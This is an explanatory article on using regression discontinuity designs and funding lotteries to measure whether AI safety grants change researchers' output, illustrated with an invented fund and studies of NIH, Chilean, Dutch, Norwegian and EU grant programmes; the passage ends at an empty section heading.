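# Regression discontinuity and lottery designs for measuring the effect of AI safety grants

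## The question a grant evaluation has to answer

Regression discontinuity designs and funding lotteries are two methods for measuring what a research grant changes. Economists have used methods like these to study public science funders such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). AI safety funders could use them to find out whether their grants lead people to do more safety work or mostly go to people who would have done it anyway.

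*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes technical AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This includes testing how dangerous a system is, building systems that do what their designers want, developing tools to monitor and control systems in use, and preparing for the failures that happen anyway. Safety research is hard to separate from ordinary AI research. A training method that makes models more accurate in general may also make them safer, but the analysts at ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, would probably not count a paper about it as safety research. They also note that the field has no widely accepted definition, so any figure for how much safety work a person does depends partly on the definition used.

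Governments, philanthropies and AI companies all pay for AI safety work. The UK government's AI Security Institute offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund (*Grants*). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the philanthropy Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Some funds combine all three sources. The AI Security Institute lists the backers of one such fund in *The Alignment Project*, including government bodies from three countries, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round.

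Applicants to the Challenge Fund must propose "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Nobody can check this demanding condition by reading the proposal. The main question in evaluating any of these grants afterwards is similar: how much of the grantee's later safety work would have happened without the grant?

What the grantee would have done without the money is the *counterfactual*. In the notation of EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a methods guide from a network of political scientists, Yᵢ(1) is the outcome for person i with the treatment (here, a grant) and Yᵢ(0) is the outcome for the same person without it. The effect of the grant on that person is the difference:

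effect on person i = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

An evaluator can observe a grantee's outcome with the grant, but not what it would have been without the grant. For a rejected applicant, only the outcome without the grant can be observed. Because nobody can directly calculate the effect on any one person, evaluators estimate an average effect over a group, using other people's outcomes in place of the missing ones. Most of the difficulty is in finding a suitable comparison group.

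### An invented fund

The fund in this example and all its figures are invented. Reviewers score 100 applicants from 0 to 100, and the fund makes 30 grants. Some years later, someone counts the applicants' papers and finds that, on average, 60% of a funded applicant's papers are on safety, compared with 35% of a rejected applicant's.

A fund in this position could truthfully report that its grantees do far more safety work than the people it turned down, but it could not attribute the whole 25-point gap to its grants. Twenty of those points existed before anyone applied, when the eventual grantees had 50% of their papers on safety and those later turned down had 30%.

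This is *selection bias*, a difference between two groups that comes from how people got into them and that readers can mistake for an effect of the grant. A competent funder probably can't avoid creating it. Reviewers are supposed to pick the applicants who look most likely to do good safety work, and if they choose well, those applicants will do more safety work than the rest with or without the money.

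Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one improves the estimate. The funded group rose by 10 points (from 50 to 60) and the rejected group by 5 (from 30 to 35), which leaves 5 points that might be due to the grants. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and anything that pushed everybody towards safety at the same pace, such as growing public attention to the subject.

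But this assumes that without grants the funded applicants would also have risen by 5 points. Suppose reviewers were good at spotting people who were already moving into safety. One applicant has just left a job making models faster and has half-written a first safety paper; another has agreed to join a safety group in the autumn. The reviewers read about this in the proposals, but it doesn't show in the applicants' past publications, so the earlier gap of 20 points doesn't capture it. The funded applicants might then have gone from 50% to 60% without grants, in which case the true effect is zero.

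Every estimate here comes from a different guess at the same missing number, the share of safety papers that grantees would have written without the money:

| Stand-in for the counterfactual | Safety share without the grant | Effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants' later share | 35% | 25 points |
| Grantees' own earlier share | 50% | 10 points |
| Grantees' earlier share plus the rejected group's rise | 55% | 5 points |
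| Grantees already moving into safety | 60% | 0 points |

If each grantee writes ten papers after the award, six of them are on safety. In the third row, 5.5 of those six would have existed anyway, so the grant accounts for half a paper per person, or 15 papers across all 30 grantees. In the first row, it accounts for 75. A funder deciding whether to repeat the programme would presumably want to know which figure is closer to the truth, but it can't tell from the counts alone.

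The subtraction could also underestimate the effect of the grants. People who already spend half their time on safety have less room to increase it than people who spend a third, and some grantees may have applied after an unusually safety-heavy period and would have drifted back without support. Grantees might therefore have risen by less than 5 points on their own. An overestimate seems more likely because of selection into safety funding, but that is a judgement about reviewers and applicants which the publication figures do not test.

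*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) studied applications to the NIH between 1980 and 2000 and counted the papers each researcher published, whatever the topic. Better-qualified and more motivated researchers tend to win more grants and would also publish more without them, so a plain comparison of winners and losers overstates the effect. Jacob and Lefgren adjusted for reviewers' scores, applicants' past output and a good deal of personal information. They still treated the adjusted figure as an upper bound, because reviewers and applicants may know things that aren't in the data. A safety funder with less data on its applicants could adjust for less, so it would have more reason to distrust its estimate.

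### Asking the grantees

A cheaper approach is to ask grantees, who know their own plans better than any statistician does, what they would have done without the grant. In *Evaluation and self-report additionality*, Overman (2012) found that British government evaluations relied heavily on such answers, and he was sceptical of them. He argued that it is hard to imagine a world without the grant, and that the people asked to do so are often receiving money from the scheme. A researcher who hopes for a renewal has a reason not to say that the work would have gone ahead anyway.

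Programmes that chose their participants at random provide better evidence, because an evaluator knows the average effect and can compare people's answers with it. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, made this comparison for a Nigerian business plan competition whose winners received about $50,000 each. He asked winners to imagine that they had lost, and losers to imagine that they had won. Both groups overestimated how much winning helped a firm grow. According to the 2016 working-paper version, the losers thought they would have grown more with the prize than the winners actually did, and the winners thought they would have grown less without it than the losers did. Applicants were fairly well placed to answer, since they had spent four days learning to write a business plan and had set out how they would use the money.

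Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, ran a similar check on three US employment programmes. In two of them, participants' opinions of how much the programme had helped were essentially unrelated to the effects that the experiments implied for people like them. In the third, a Connecticut programme, the relation was positive but modest, and Smith and colleagues suspect that a better-worded question explains the difference. Participants may instead be judging a programme by how their own outcomes changed from before to after, as answers followed that change in the job-training programme covered by the companion paper, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* A grantee of the invented fund who reasoned this way would see a rise from 50% to 60% and credit the grant with all 10 points, unaware of the 5-point rise among people who got no money.

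Self-reports are more accurate in some cases. Jakiela and her co-authors, who ran an experiment with cash grants and training in Africa, found that participants held remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected their choice of occupation. The losers in McKenzie's study were also about right on how much a prize would have raised their chances of running a firm, although he notes that the effect may have been close to the largest possible, which would make it easy to guess. People may be better at judging whether they would be in a line of work than how much more they would have done in it. Choosing a research topic seems closer to the first kind of judgement, so grantees' answers may deserve somewhat more weight here than in a study of company growth. Still, McKenzie's winners overestimated the prize's effect even on whether their firms survived, and none of these studies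 asked researchers about research. AI safety talent programmes publish no comparison groups, so outsiders currently have nothing to check participants' answers against.

### Fairer comparisons

Evaluators call the people who receive a grant the *treatment group* and the people whose outcomes are used to estimate the counterfactual the *comparison group*. In the invented fund, the 70 rejected applicants are a poor comparison group because reviewers rejected them for reasons related to their future work. *Random assignment* avoids this problem by using a draw to decide who gets the money, so neither an applicant's half-written paper nor a reviewer's hunch affects the choice. On average, the two groups then start out alike in everything, including things nobody recorded.

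"On average" leaves room for luck. One particular draw might happen to give grants to more of the committed people. How much this matters depends on how widely applicants differ from one another, and the usual measure of that is the *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance between one person's figure and the group's average. (Strictly, it is the square root of the average squared distance.) Suppose that in each group of the invented fund the safety share has a standard deviation of 30 points, so that a grantee with 30% or 90% of papers on safety is nothing unusual. The typical error from luck in the gap between 30 funded and 70 rejected applicants, which statisticians call the standard error, is then

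30 × √(1/30 + 1/70) ≈ 6.5 points

A 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of an estimate. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. For the raw gap of 25 points, the interval runs from about 12 to 38. For the 5-point estimate, if individual applicants' changes over time also have a standard deviation of 30 points, it runs from about −8 to 18, which covers anything from some harm to a large benefit.

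A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for selection bias. The interval around the raw gap is far from zero, so a careless evaluator could call the result highly significant even though most of the gap existed before the grants. When the comparison is fair, even a wide interval can be useful. Jacob and Lefgren used the upper end of theirs as a limit on how much a standard NIH research grant added, and that limit was still low compared with the about 14 papers that unsuccessful applicants published in five years.

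Few funders would agree to stop judging applications, but two designs recover some of the strength of random assignment while leaving reviewers a role.

A *regression discontinuity design* compares applicants who scored just above a funding cutoff with those just below it. If the invented fund paid everyone who scored 70 or more, applicants who scored 69 and 71 would probably have had similar plans, so a jump in later safety work at the cutoff would suggest that the grant caused it.

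In a *funding lottery*, reviewers select the applications they judge fundable or cannot tell apart, and a random draw decides which of those get money. The losers can serve as a comparison group because they differ from the winners only by chance, but the measured effect applies only to the kind of applicant who reached the draw.

Evaluators use regression discontinuity much more than randomisation. The consultancy Frontier Economics reviewed 30 evaluations for UKRI, Britain's public research funder, in *Rapid evidence review of counterfactual methodologies to evaluate research and innovation programmes* (2024). It found regression discontinuity among the common methods and randomised trials among the rarer ones. More of the evaluations covered innovation programmes, such as support for firms, than research programmes.

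## Comparing applicants on either side of a score cutoff

A regression discontinuity design requires a score for every applicant (the *running variable*), a cutoff that separates funded from rejected applicants, and later outcome data for applicants on both sides. In a *sharp* design, everyone at or above the cutoff gets a grant and nobody below it does. If there are exceptions, the design is *fuzzy*, and the next section covers that case.

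Write X for an applicant's score, c for the cutoff and Y for the outcome, such as the share of later papers on safety. The design aims to estimate

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

which is the average effect of a grant on applicants who score exactly c. (E stands for an average, taken over the group after the bar.) Applicants a hair above c have grants and applicants a hair below don't, so if the two groups are otherwise alike, τ equals the jump in the average outcome between them:

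τ = lim x↓c E[Y | X = x] − lim x↑c E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the limit of the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, and the second is the limit from below.

This is a *local effect* because it describes only applicants at the cutoff. Everyone who scored 95 received a grant, so the data contain no unfunded applicants with that score to compare them with. A funder deciding whether to make a few more or a few fewer grants would still want the effect at the cutoff, but its most important grantees may have scored well above it.

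### Estimating the jump

Suppose the 100 applicants to the invented fund, which pays everyone with a score of 70 or more, fall into these bands:

| Score | Applicants | Safety share before applying | Safety share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 30 | 22% | 27% |
| 50–59 | 20 | 32% | 37% |
| 60–69 | 20 | 40% | 45% |
| 70–79 | 15 | 46% | 56% |
| 80–89 | 10 | 52% | 62% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 58% | 68% |

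These bands give the same overall averages for funded and rejected applicants as before.

The two bands next to the cutoff differ by 56 − 45 = 11 points. This is less than half the raw gap of 25, but it is still too large an estimate of the grants' effect. The safety share rises with the score on both sides of the cutoff, and applicants in the seventies scored about ten points higher than applicants in the sixties, so some of the 11-point gap would exist without any grants.

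*Local linear regression* deals with this by fitting a straight line on each side and comparing the two lines' values at the cutoff. Below the cutoff, the later share rises from 37% at a score of about 55 to 45% at about 65, so the line reaches 49% at the cutoff of 70. Above it, the share falls from 62% at about 85 to 56% at about 75, so the line reaches 53% at 70. The estimated effect is the difference, 4 percentage points.

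A real analysis would use individual applicants rather than band averages. It would choose a, τ, b and d to fit

Yᵢ = a + τDᵢ + b(Xᵢ − c) + dDᵢ(Xᵢ − c) + errorᵢ

where Dᵢ is 1 for a funded applicant and 0 for a rejected one. Here a is the predicted outcome at the cutoff without a grant, b is the slope below the cutoff and b + d the slope above it. The fit minimises the sum of squared errors, usually with more weight on applicants near the cutoff. A common choice, the triangular kernel, gives each applicant the weight 1 − |Xᵢ − c|/h, which falls from one at the cutoff to zero at a distance h. Anyone further away than h drops out.

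That distance is the *bandwidth*. The calculation above used a bandwidth of 20 points, which includes 65 of the 100 applicants. A wider bandwidth would reduce the error from luck by including more people, but a straight line might then fit badly, and a bend in the true relationship between score and outcome could look like a jump at the cutoff. A narrower one reduces that risk but includes fewer people. Automatic methods aim to minimize the expected squared error, which counts both sources of error.

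In *The Impact of National Research Funds*, Benavente, Crespi and colleagues (2012) studied FONDECYT, Chile's main public fund for basic research. They used one of these methods to choose a bandwidth, then tried others around it. The automatically chosen bandwidth gave a local linear estimate of 5.6 extra publications per grant, and a somewhat wider one gave 4.2. The narrowest gave 14, with a standard error of nearly 12, which is too imprecise to be of much use. All the estimates were positive, but any one of them alone would give readers a false idea of how precisely the effect is known.

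The estimated effect also depends on the shape of the fitted line, especially when a study uses applicants far from the cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren mostly fitted a curve to their NIH data, and a standard research grant appeared to add 38 citations, a figure they could not distinguish from zero. With a straight line instead, the same grant appeared to reduce a researcher's citations by 161, a statistically significant result.

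In the invented fund, the 4-point estimate is also very uncertain. Each line's value at the cutoff is one and a half times the average of the nearer band minus half the average of the farther one. If applicants within a band differ with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the jump is

30 × √(2.25/20 + 0.25/20 + 2.25/15 + 0.25/10) ≈ 16 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −29 to 37 points. The raw gap had a standard error of only 6.5 points, but it didn't measure the effect of the grants. Adjusting for applicants' earlier work would narrow the interval somewhat, but one round of a small fund probably doesn't have enough applicants for this design on its own.

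### What has to hold at the cutoff

The jump equals the effect of the grant only if applicants' potential outcomes vary smoothly with the score. People at 70 should do about as much safety work as people at 69 if neither group gets a grant, and also if both do. Nobody can test this directly, but an evaluator can run the same regression on something measured before the award, such as the number of papers each applicant had published. The grant can't have changed that number, so a jump in it would mean that the two groups already differed.

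The invented fund passes this balance check. At the cutoff, the lines for the earlier safety share reach 44% from below and 43% from above, although the full groups differed by 20 percentage points.

Real studies sometimes fail this check. For standard NIH research grants, Jacob and Lefgren's cutoff method estimated that winners had about 5.5 fewer publications than comparable losers in the ten years before they applied, when the average was about 25. Studies that check many characteristics should expect a few failures by chance (about one in twenty at the usual threshold), and a joint test of all 24 characteristics they checked was not significant. But a joint test of the four measures of earlier output and funding, which are the most likely to predict later output, was significant. Jacob and Lefgren concluded that their cutoff estimate for these grants was probably too low. The same check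 showed no clear problem for postdoctoral fellowships.

The design also fails if somebody can place a particular applicant just above the cutoff. For example, a reviewer who knows that the cutoff is 70 might raise a friend's score from 69 to 71, and the friend may have unusually good plans that the publication record doesn't show. Applicants trying to write better proposals and reviewers scoring erratically do no harm, because neither gives anyone precise control over a score. If reviewers often move applicants over the cutoff, there will be too few applicants just below it and too many just above it. A *density test* counts applicants in narrow score bins and checks whether the count jumps at the cutoff.

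Benavente and colleagues found no such jump in Chile, but their running variable was a standardised ranking, which probably makes the test less informative than it would be for raw scores. In a plain ranking, every place holds exactly one applicant, so the count stays flat even if a reviewer has moved a favourite up the list. Jacob and Lefgren instead argued that NIH applicants had no direct control over their scores and that nobody knew the cutoff until reviewers had scored all the applications.

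Finally, the design requires that nothing else change at the same score. If the invented fund also offered its grantees a desk in a safety group and introductions to senior researchers, the 4-point jump would be the combined effect of the grant, the desk and the introductions. No statistical test can separate these effects, so an evaluator has to read the programme's rules and ask its staff what else changes at the cutoff. Having many cutoffs helps because an unrelated rule is unlikely to coincide with all of them.

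Grants almost always bring prestige as well as money, but one European programme made it possible to test the two separately. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina and colleagues, 2024) studied the SME Instrument, an EU scheme for small firms in which some applicants received a "quality stamp" but no funding. The stamp had no effect on their performance, whereas grants had sizeable effects on a wide range of outcomes. For firms, at least, the money seems to have mattered more than the endorsement. Researchers may care more about an endorsement than firms do, so a similar test on researchers could give a different result.

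### Scores in real grant programmes

Textbook versions of the design assume a finely graded score and one cutoff, fixed in advance. Grant programmes rarely have either.

Many panels give whole-number grades, which leaves large groups of tied applicants and nobody close to the cutoff on either side. If the lowest funded grade is 6 and the highest rejected grade is 5, the regression has to extend its lines across the whole gap, and there are no data in between to test whether a straight line is right. Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani (2023), in *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines*, faced this problem with the Research Council of Norway, where panels agree on a whole-number grade after discussion. They also had individual reviewers' grades and used the average as a finer running variable. They thought this average was plausibly a better guide than the agreed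 grade to the rankings behind the funding decisions, because it combines several reviewers' opinions in finer steps.

Scores also depend on who gave them. *The Effects of Research Grants on Scientific Productivity and Utilisation* (Lanser and van Dalen, 2013) studies STW, a Dutch funder of applied research, where each jury rated about 18 proposals and low scores were best. Cutoffs ranged from 5.3 to 8.2, so a proposal with a score of 6 would have won money from the most generous jury but not from the strictest. The usual remedy is to subtract each jury's cutoff from its scores, which puts every cutoff at zero, and then pool the data. The pooled estimate is an average of many local effects, and each jury contributes only a few proposals near its cutoff. An applicant who narrowly won in a strong group may be quite unlike one who narrowly won in a weak group.

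Cutoffs that move from year to year raise a similar problem. If applicants in some years both win more often and publish more, pooling the years can make a difference between years look like an effect of grants. In Norway, Adda and colleagues estimated that a grant added 5.1 articles over three years to the roughly nine that unfunded applicants wrote. After they adjusted for the year of application, the estimate fell to 1.2, with a standard error of 1.9. None of their overall estimates remained statistically significant, so the large unadjusted estimates deserve little confidence.

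Often no record of the cutoff exists, so evaluators have to infer it from who was funded. Lanser and van Dalen placed it halfway between the last funded and first unfunded proposal. Where a jury's awards did not follow its scores exactly, they chose the cutoff that left the fewest exceptions. Adda and colleagues did not know which panel had handled each application, so they set the cutoff for each programme and year at the score that 85% of funded applicants exceeded. Jacob and Lefgren excluded 5,089 applications from NIH institutes and years in which more than a tenth of decisions went against the inferred cutoff. A misplaced cutoff groups some funded applicants with rejected ones, which makes a jump in outcomes at the cutoff harder to detect.

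The problem is worse if the people who choose the cutoff can see whom it lets in. Suppose the invented fund's committee has a ranked list of names and plans to stop at 72, but lowers the cutoff to 70 to include someone everyone admires. No reviewer altered a score, so the density test would not detect the change, even though the committee chose the lowest-ranked grantee for reasons unrelated to the score. An evaluator can leave out the applicants right at the cutoff and check whether the estimate stays about the same. A funder can prevent the problem by fixing the number of grants, or the budget, before anyone sees the list. The SME Instrument came close to this. As Santoleri explains in *The effects of R&D grants*, outside experts ranked the firms in each competition, and the available budget ultimately determined the winners.

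### Treating a narrow window as if it were randomised

The regression approach assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the score. An alternative assumes that scores within a very narrow window around the cutoff are effectively random. For example, reviewers who gave one proposal 69 and another 70 might easily have done the reverse on a different day. If this assumption holds, the evaluator can compare the average outcomes of just-funded and just-rejected applicants as in an experiment, without fitting regression lines.

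Suppose four rejected applicants to the invented fund scored 68 or 69 and three funded applicants scored 70 or 71. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven get grants. The evaluator calculates the gap in later safety work between the two groups for each choice and counts how often it is at least as large as the actual gap. This needs no assumption about how outcomes vary from person to person, which is an advantage in small groups. But luck alone would put all three funded applicants ahead of all four rejected ones one time in 35, and any less extreme result would be inconclusive.

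The window has to be narrow because this approach doesn't adjust for the slope. At the slopes in the table, a two-point difference in average score accounts for a difference of about 1.4 points in safety share. Across the full bands from 60 to 79, the slope accounts for 7 points, which is more than the estimated effect of the grant. Evaluators commonly widen the window only as long as applicants' earlier characteristics stay balanced between the two sides.

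This approach works better with whole-number grades than fitting lines does. Adda and colleagues used a version of it. They compared funded and unfunded applicants who had the same agreed grade, and assumed that the choice among them was as good as random after adjusting for observable differences. That is a strong assumption in Norway, where rankings also took account of demographics and finer grades on particular criteria, and a separate board made the final decisions. If board members chose the applicants they thought most promising among those tied on 6, the comparison has the selection bias that the design was meant to remove. Breaking ties by lottery would avoid this problem.

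### NIH grants from 1980 to 2000

Jacob and Lefgren's NIH study is the best-known application of the design to research grants. Reviewers at the NIH scored proposals from 1 (best) to 5, and each institute or unit generally funded the best-scoring ones until its money ran out. No single cutoff applied across the agency during the study period, and the NIH has since abandoned paylines, its published cutoffs. Jacob and Lefgren inferred the cutoffs from the awards and allowed for the exceptions that officials made.

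Jacob and Lefgren studied R01 grants, the standard kind for established researchers, and postdoctoral fellowships, which supported people who had just finished their doctorates. The R01 grants were worth about $1.7 million on average. The final samples contained 54,742 R01 applications and 13,462 fellowship applications. To match applicants to their publications reliably, Jacob and Lefgren kept only people with uncommon surnames. They also left out every application that answered a request for proposals, so their results provide little evidence about targeted calls, where the funder sets the topic.

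A fellowship added about 0.9 publications over the next five years, compared with the 4.6 that unsuccessful applicants published. The published version, Jacob and Lefgren (2011), *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, puts the increase at about one publication, or 20%. In Jacob and Lefgren's adjusted comparison, fellows were also more likely to publish at all, so the fellowship seems to have brought people into research as well as increasing the output of active researchers.

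Jacob and Lefgren's other well-known result, for R01 grants, is also about one extra publication in five years, but that is an increase of only 7%. This percentage comes from a comparison that adjusts for scores and past output. The comparison at the cutoff gave an estimate of 0.85 extra publications, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.8. The interval includes zero, but since unsuccessful applicants published an average of 14.5, it makes an increase of more than about a fifth unlikely. The failed balance check on earlier publications makes that upper limit less reliable.

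Jacob and Lefgren's main suggestion for why $1.7 million had so little effect is that researchers who lose an NIH grant find money elsewhere (*displacement*), so the study compares people who have an NIH grant with people who mostly have other support. They checked the acknowledgements of 840 papers by R01 applicants. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were less likely to mention NIH money, but just as likely to mention at least one source of funding (about 82% did). Most papers drew on several sources, often through co-authors, so a single rejection would seldom stop a good project.

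The acknowledgements are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Papers that nobody wrote for lack of money have no acknowledgements to count, and the sample was too small to compare applicants usefully at the cutoff. Extra money might also make little difference to researchers who already have well-equipped laboratories. Under either explanation, the estimate is the effect of an NIH grant compared with the applicant's next-best option, and the effect could well be larger where other funders are scarce. The whole NIH budget could also matter a great deal even if each marginal grant matters little, because rejected applicants can fall back on other money only if someone provides it.

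Grants that have little effect on publications may still affect careers. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* followed people who applied for NIH fellowships between 1996 and 2008 and found that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. Jacob and Lefgren had found no effect of fellowships on NIH funding six to ten years after the application. The two studies cover different periods and use different measures, so the disagreement may be smaller than it appears.

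### Dutch, Chilean and European programmes

The Dutch study is especially relevant to funders who want to steer research, because it separates an open programme from targeted calls. STW's grants averaged about €400,000 and mostly paid for a PhD student or a postdoc. Lanser and van Dalen examined 1,572 applications from 1997 to 2005 and counted publications from the second to the fifth year after each application.

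Lanser and van Dalen found no evidence of an effect in the open programme, where a grant added 0.8 publications with a standard error of 1.2. In the targeted calls, a grant added about six publications, one of them written with someone from industry. They note that one more PhD student might produce roughly that many. They suggest that STW may have been good at picking promising fields, although their data can't establish the reason.

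The result for targeted calls rests on only 219 applications, 99 of them successful. Its standard error is 2.7, so it is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from one to eleven publications. In robustness checks the estimate ranged up to 17, which is hard to believe for a grant that pays for one junior researcher. The balance check found no significant difference in earlier publications, but it was too imprecise to rule out a difference of six papers. The main estimate adjusts for earlier publications, which helps, but the just-funded and just-rejected applicants could still have differed in ways that the records don't show.

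In Norway, by contrast, Adda and colleagues found that grants from open calls raised output more than grants from targeted calls when they weighted publications by the journal's influence. The effects on the unweighted number of publications did not differ significantly. These estimates did not adjust for the year of application, although that adjustment had greatly changed the overall results. Together, the two studies give no good reason to think that targeted calls are generally more or less effective than open ones.

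In Chile, Benavente and colleagues compared 886 researchers who won a first FONDECYT grant between 1988 and 1997 with 2,257 who applied and never won one. Their most cautious estimate was that a grant added about two publications over six years, a period in which the rejected applicants averaged three. They found no effect on citations per publication. FONDECYT's grants were small, and researchers had to submit a paper to a journal before they could close a project, a requirement that rewards quantity more than quality.

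The researchers excluded rejected applicants who won a grant on a later attempt, and grantees who won another grant within six years, which may have distorted these figures. Both exclusions depend on what happened after the first decision, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable even at the cutoff. An earlier evaluation of the same programme, also titled *The Impact of National Research Funds*, used the same design on projects from 1988 to 1995 and found no significant effect on publications or their quality.

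The SME Instrument had larger effects, but it funded firms rather than researchers, with grants of up to €2.5 million. According to Adda and colleagues' summary of a 2020 version of the study, early grants for working out a business concept had no effect on patenting, while later grants for product development raised citation-weighted patents by 15% to 31%. Small firms that miss out on a grant may have fewer other sources of funding than NIH researchers do. The pattern of effects that Santoleri and colleagues found fits this explanation, as the grants appeared to ease firms' shortage of finance.

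Nearly all these results concern how much people produced. Publication counts don't show whether a Dutch researcher who published six more papers after a targeted call moved into the funder's chosen field or wrote more on the old subject. This is a serious gap for an AI safety funder, because a grant could move half of someone's work into safety without changing their total output. Jacob and Lefgren roughly measured research direction by checking whether applicants published in the journals that an institute's other grantees used most. Their adjusted comparison suggested that fellows moved about 9% closer to the institute's field. At the cutoff, they could not distinguish the effect of either fellowships or R01 grants on direction from zero.

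## When scores inform the decision but do not settle it

In the invented fund, everyone who scored 70 or more got a grant. Real funders rarely follow their scores so exactly. NIH officials made exceptions in the years that Jacob and Lefgren studied, and in Norway separate boards made the final decisions. An evaluator can still use a cutoff that raises the chance of funding without fully determining who gets funded, which is called a *fuzzy design*.

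### Dividing one jump by another

Suppose staff at the invented fund can overrule the ranking. They fund 70% of applicants just above the cutoff and 20% of those just below it. Comparing funded with rejected applicants would bring back selection bias, because staff had their own reasons for each exception. The evaluator instead compares everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, whether or not they got money.

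Say the later safety share is 2 points higher just above the cutoff. Crossing it raised the chance of a grant by only 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. In general, with D equal to 1 for funded applicants and 0 for the rest,

τ = (lim x↓c E[Y | X = x] − lim x↑c E[Y | X = x]) / (lim x↓c E[D | X = x] − lim x↑c E[D | X = x])

The estimated effect of funding is the jump in outcomes at the cutoff divided by the jump in the probability of funding. In a sharp design, the probability of funding jumps by 1, so the estimate is simply the jump in outcomes.

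To see why the division works, sort 100 applicants at the cutoff by what staff would do with them:

| What staff would do | Applicants | Just above the cutoff | Just below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund them either way | 20 | Grant | Grant |
| Fund them only above the cutoff | 50 | Grant | No grant |
| Reject them either way | 30 | No grant | No grant |

The first and last groups are unaffected by which side of the cutoff they fall on, so the middle 50 must account for the whole jump. If the jump in the average for all 100 is 2 points, the average effect on those 50 is 4 points.

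The result is therefore the effect on applicants whose funding depended on crossing the cutoff. An evaluator can estimate how many of them there are but can't identify them, since staff might have funded any grantee with a score of 71 anyway. The estimate also leaves out everyone in the first row, which could matter a lot to a safety funder. A programme officer who overrules the reviewers to back an unknown researcher presumably expects the grant to change what that person does, and an evaluator can't use a fuzzy design to test whether it did.

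Dividing by the funding jump also magnifies the error from luck. In the invented fund, the jump in outcomes had a standard error of about 16 points when every applicant above the cutoff got a grant. With a funding jump of 0.5, the standard error of the effect is about 32 points, even if the evaluator knows the funding jump exactly.

Evaluators usually estimate the two jumps with a pair of regressions:

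Dᵢ = a₁ + πZᵢ + (lines in the score) + errorᵢ

Yᵢ = a₂ + τD̂ᵢ + (lines in the score) + errorᵢ

Here Zᵢ is 1 for an applicant at or above the cutoff and 0 otherwise, π is the jump in the probability of funding, and D̂ᵢ is the chance of funding predicted by the first equation. Economists call Z an *instrument*, something that shifts who gets the grant without otherwise affecting the outcome. Adda and colleagues, citing a 2001 result by Hahn and others, point out that the ratio of jumps and the instrument method give the same answer near the cutoff.

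### Two further assumptions

A fuzzy design needs everything that a sharp one needs, and two more things.

Crossing the cutoff must affect outcomes only through funding (the *exclusion restriction*). Suppose the invented fund sends everyone who scores 70 or more a letter saying that reviewers rated them "outstanding", and some who get no money use it to find a job in a safety group. If the letter alone adds 1 point to the average safety share above the cutoff, the jump in that share grows from 2 points to 3. The evaluator divides this by the 0.5 jump in the probability of funding and reports an effect of 6 points instead of 4, so the 1-point error becomes a 2-point error.

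Crossing the cutoff must also never make anyone less likely to get a grant (*monotonicity*). This could fail if the fund kept a reserve for promising people who narrowly missed. If 60 applicants in 100 would get a grant only above the cutoff and 10 only below it, the share funded still rises by 50 percentage points at the cutoff. If grants raise the safety share by 4 points for the 60 and by 10 points for the 10, the jump in outcomes is 0.6 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.4 points. Dividing this by the 0.5 jump in funding gives an estimate of 2.8 points, which is lower than the true effect on either group.

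Either problem will rarely show up in the data, so an evaluator has to ask staff what they tell rejected applicants and whether they set aside any money for people below the cutoff.

### A fuzzy design in Norway

In Norway, Adda and colleagues found that crossing their inferred cutoff raised the chance of funding by about 23 percentage points. Many applicants on each side had an outcome that didn't match their grade, but the jump was large compared with its standard error. This matters because the estimated effect of funding is a ratio with the jump as its denominator, and it becomes erratic when the jump might be close to zero. Applicants' earlier characteristics showed no apparent jump at the cutoff. Norwegian researchers also have few large funders besides the Research Council, so displacement should have distorted the results less than at the NIH.

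The design therefore has a usable cutoff, but its results are much less secure. Adjusting for the year of application cut the estimated effect of a grant from 5.1 articles to 1.2. The adjustment changed the gap between applicants just above and just below the cutoff by only about 0.9 articles, but dividing by the jump in funding at the cutoff turned that change into nearly four articles per grant. After the adjustment, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 2.5 articles to a gain of 5.

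Adda and colleagues then looked at 2014 applicants alone, which removes differences between years but discards 93% of the data. Most of the estimates were again between four and six extra articles, though the narrowest bandwidth gave twelve. Only that estimate was statistically significant at even the lenient 10% level. Adda and colleagues read these results, together with stronger ones for citations, as further evidence of a substantial effect. That seems too generous for the number of articles, since the estimates are also compatible with no effect.

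Their other methods are more informative. After adjusting for the year, an ordinary regression gave an effect of 1.5 articles, and the comparison among applicants who all had an agreed grade of 6 gave 1.2. Both estimates were statistically significant. They may contain some selection bias, but their closeness to the adjusted fuzzy estimate is somewhat reassuring. An increase of one or two articles on a base of nine is more believable than an increase of five.

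The window was also wide, extending 1.5 grades either side of the cutoff on a seven-point scale and including about nine-tenths of the observations in the ordinary regressions. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether straight lines fit the data for applicants quite far from the cutoff. Because the cutoffs came from the grades of funded applications, a funded application will often be at or very near the cutoff, which by itself could create part of the jump in funding.

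### When staff choose case by case

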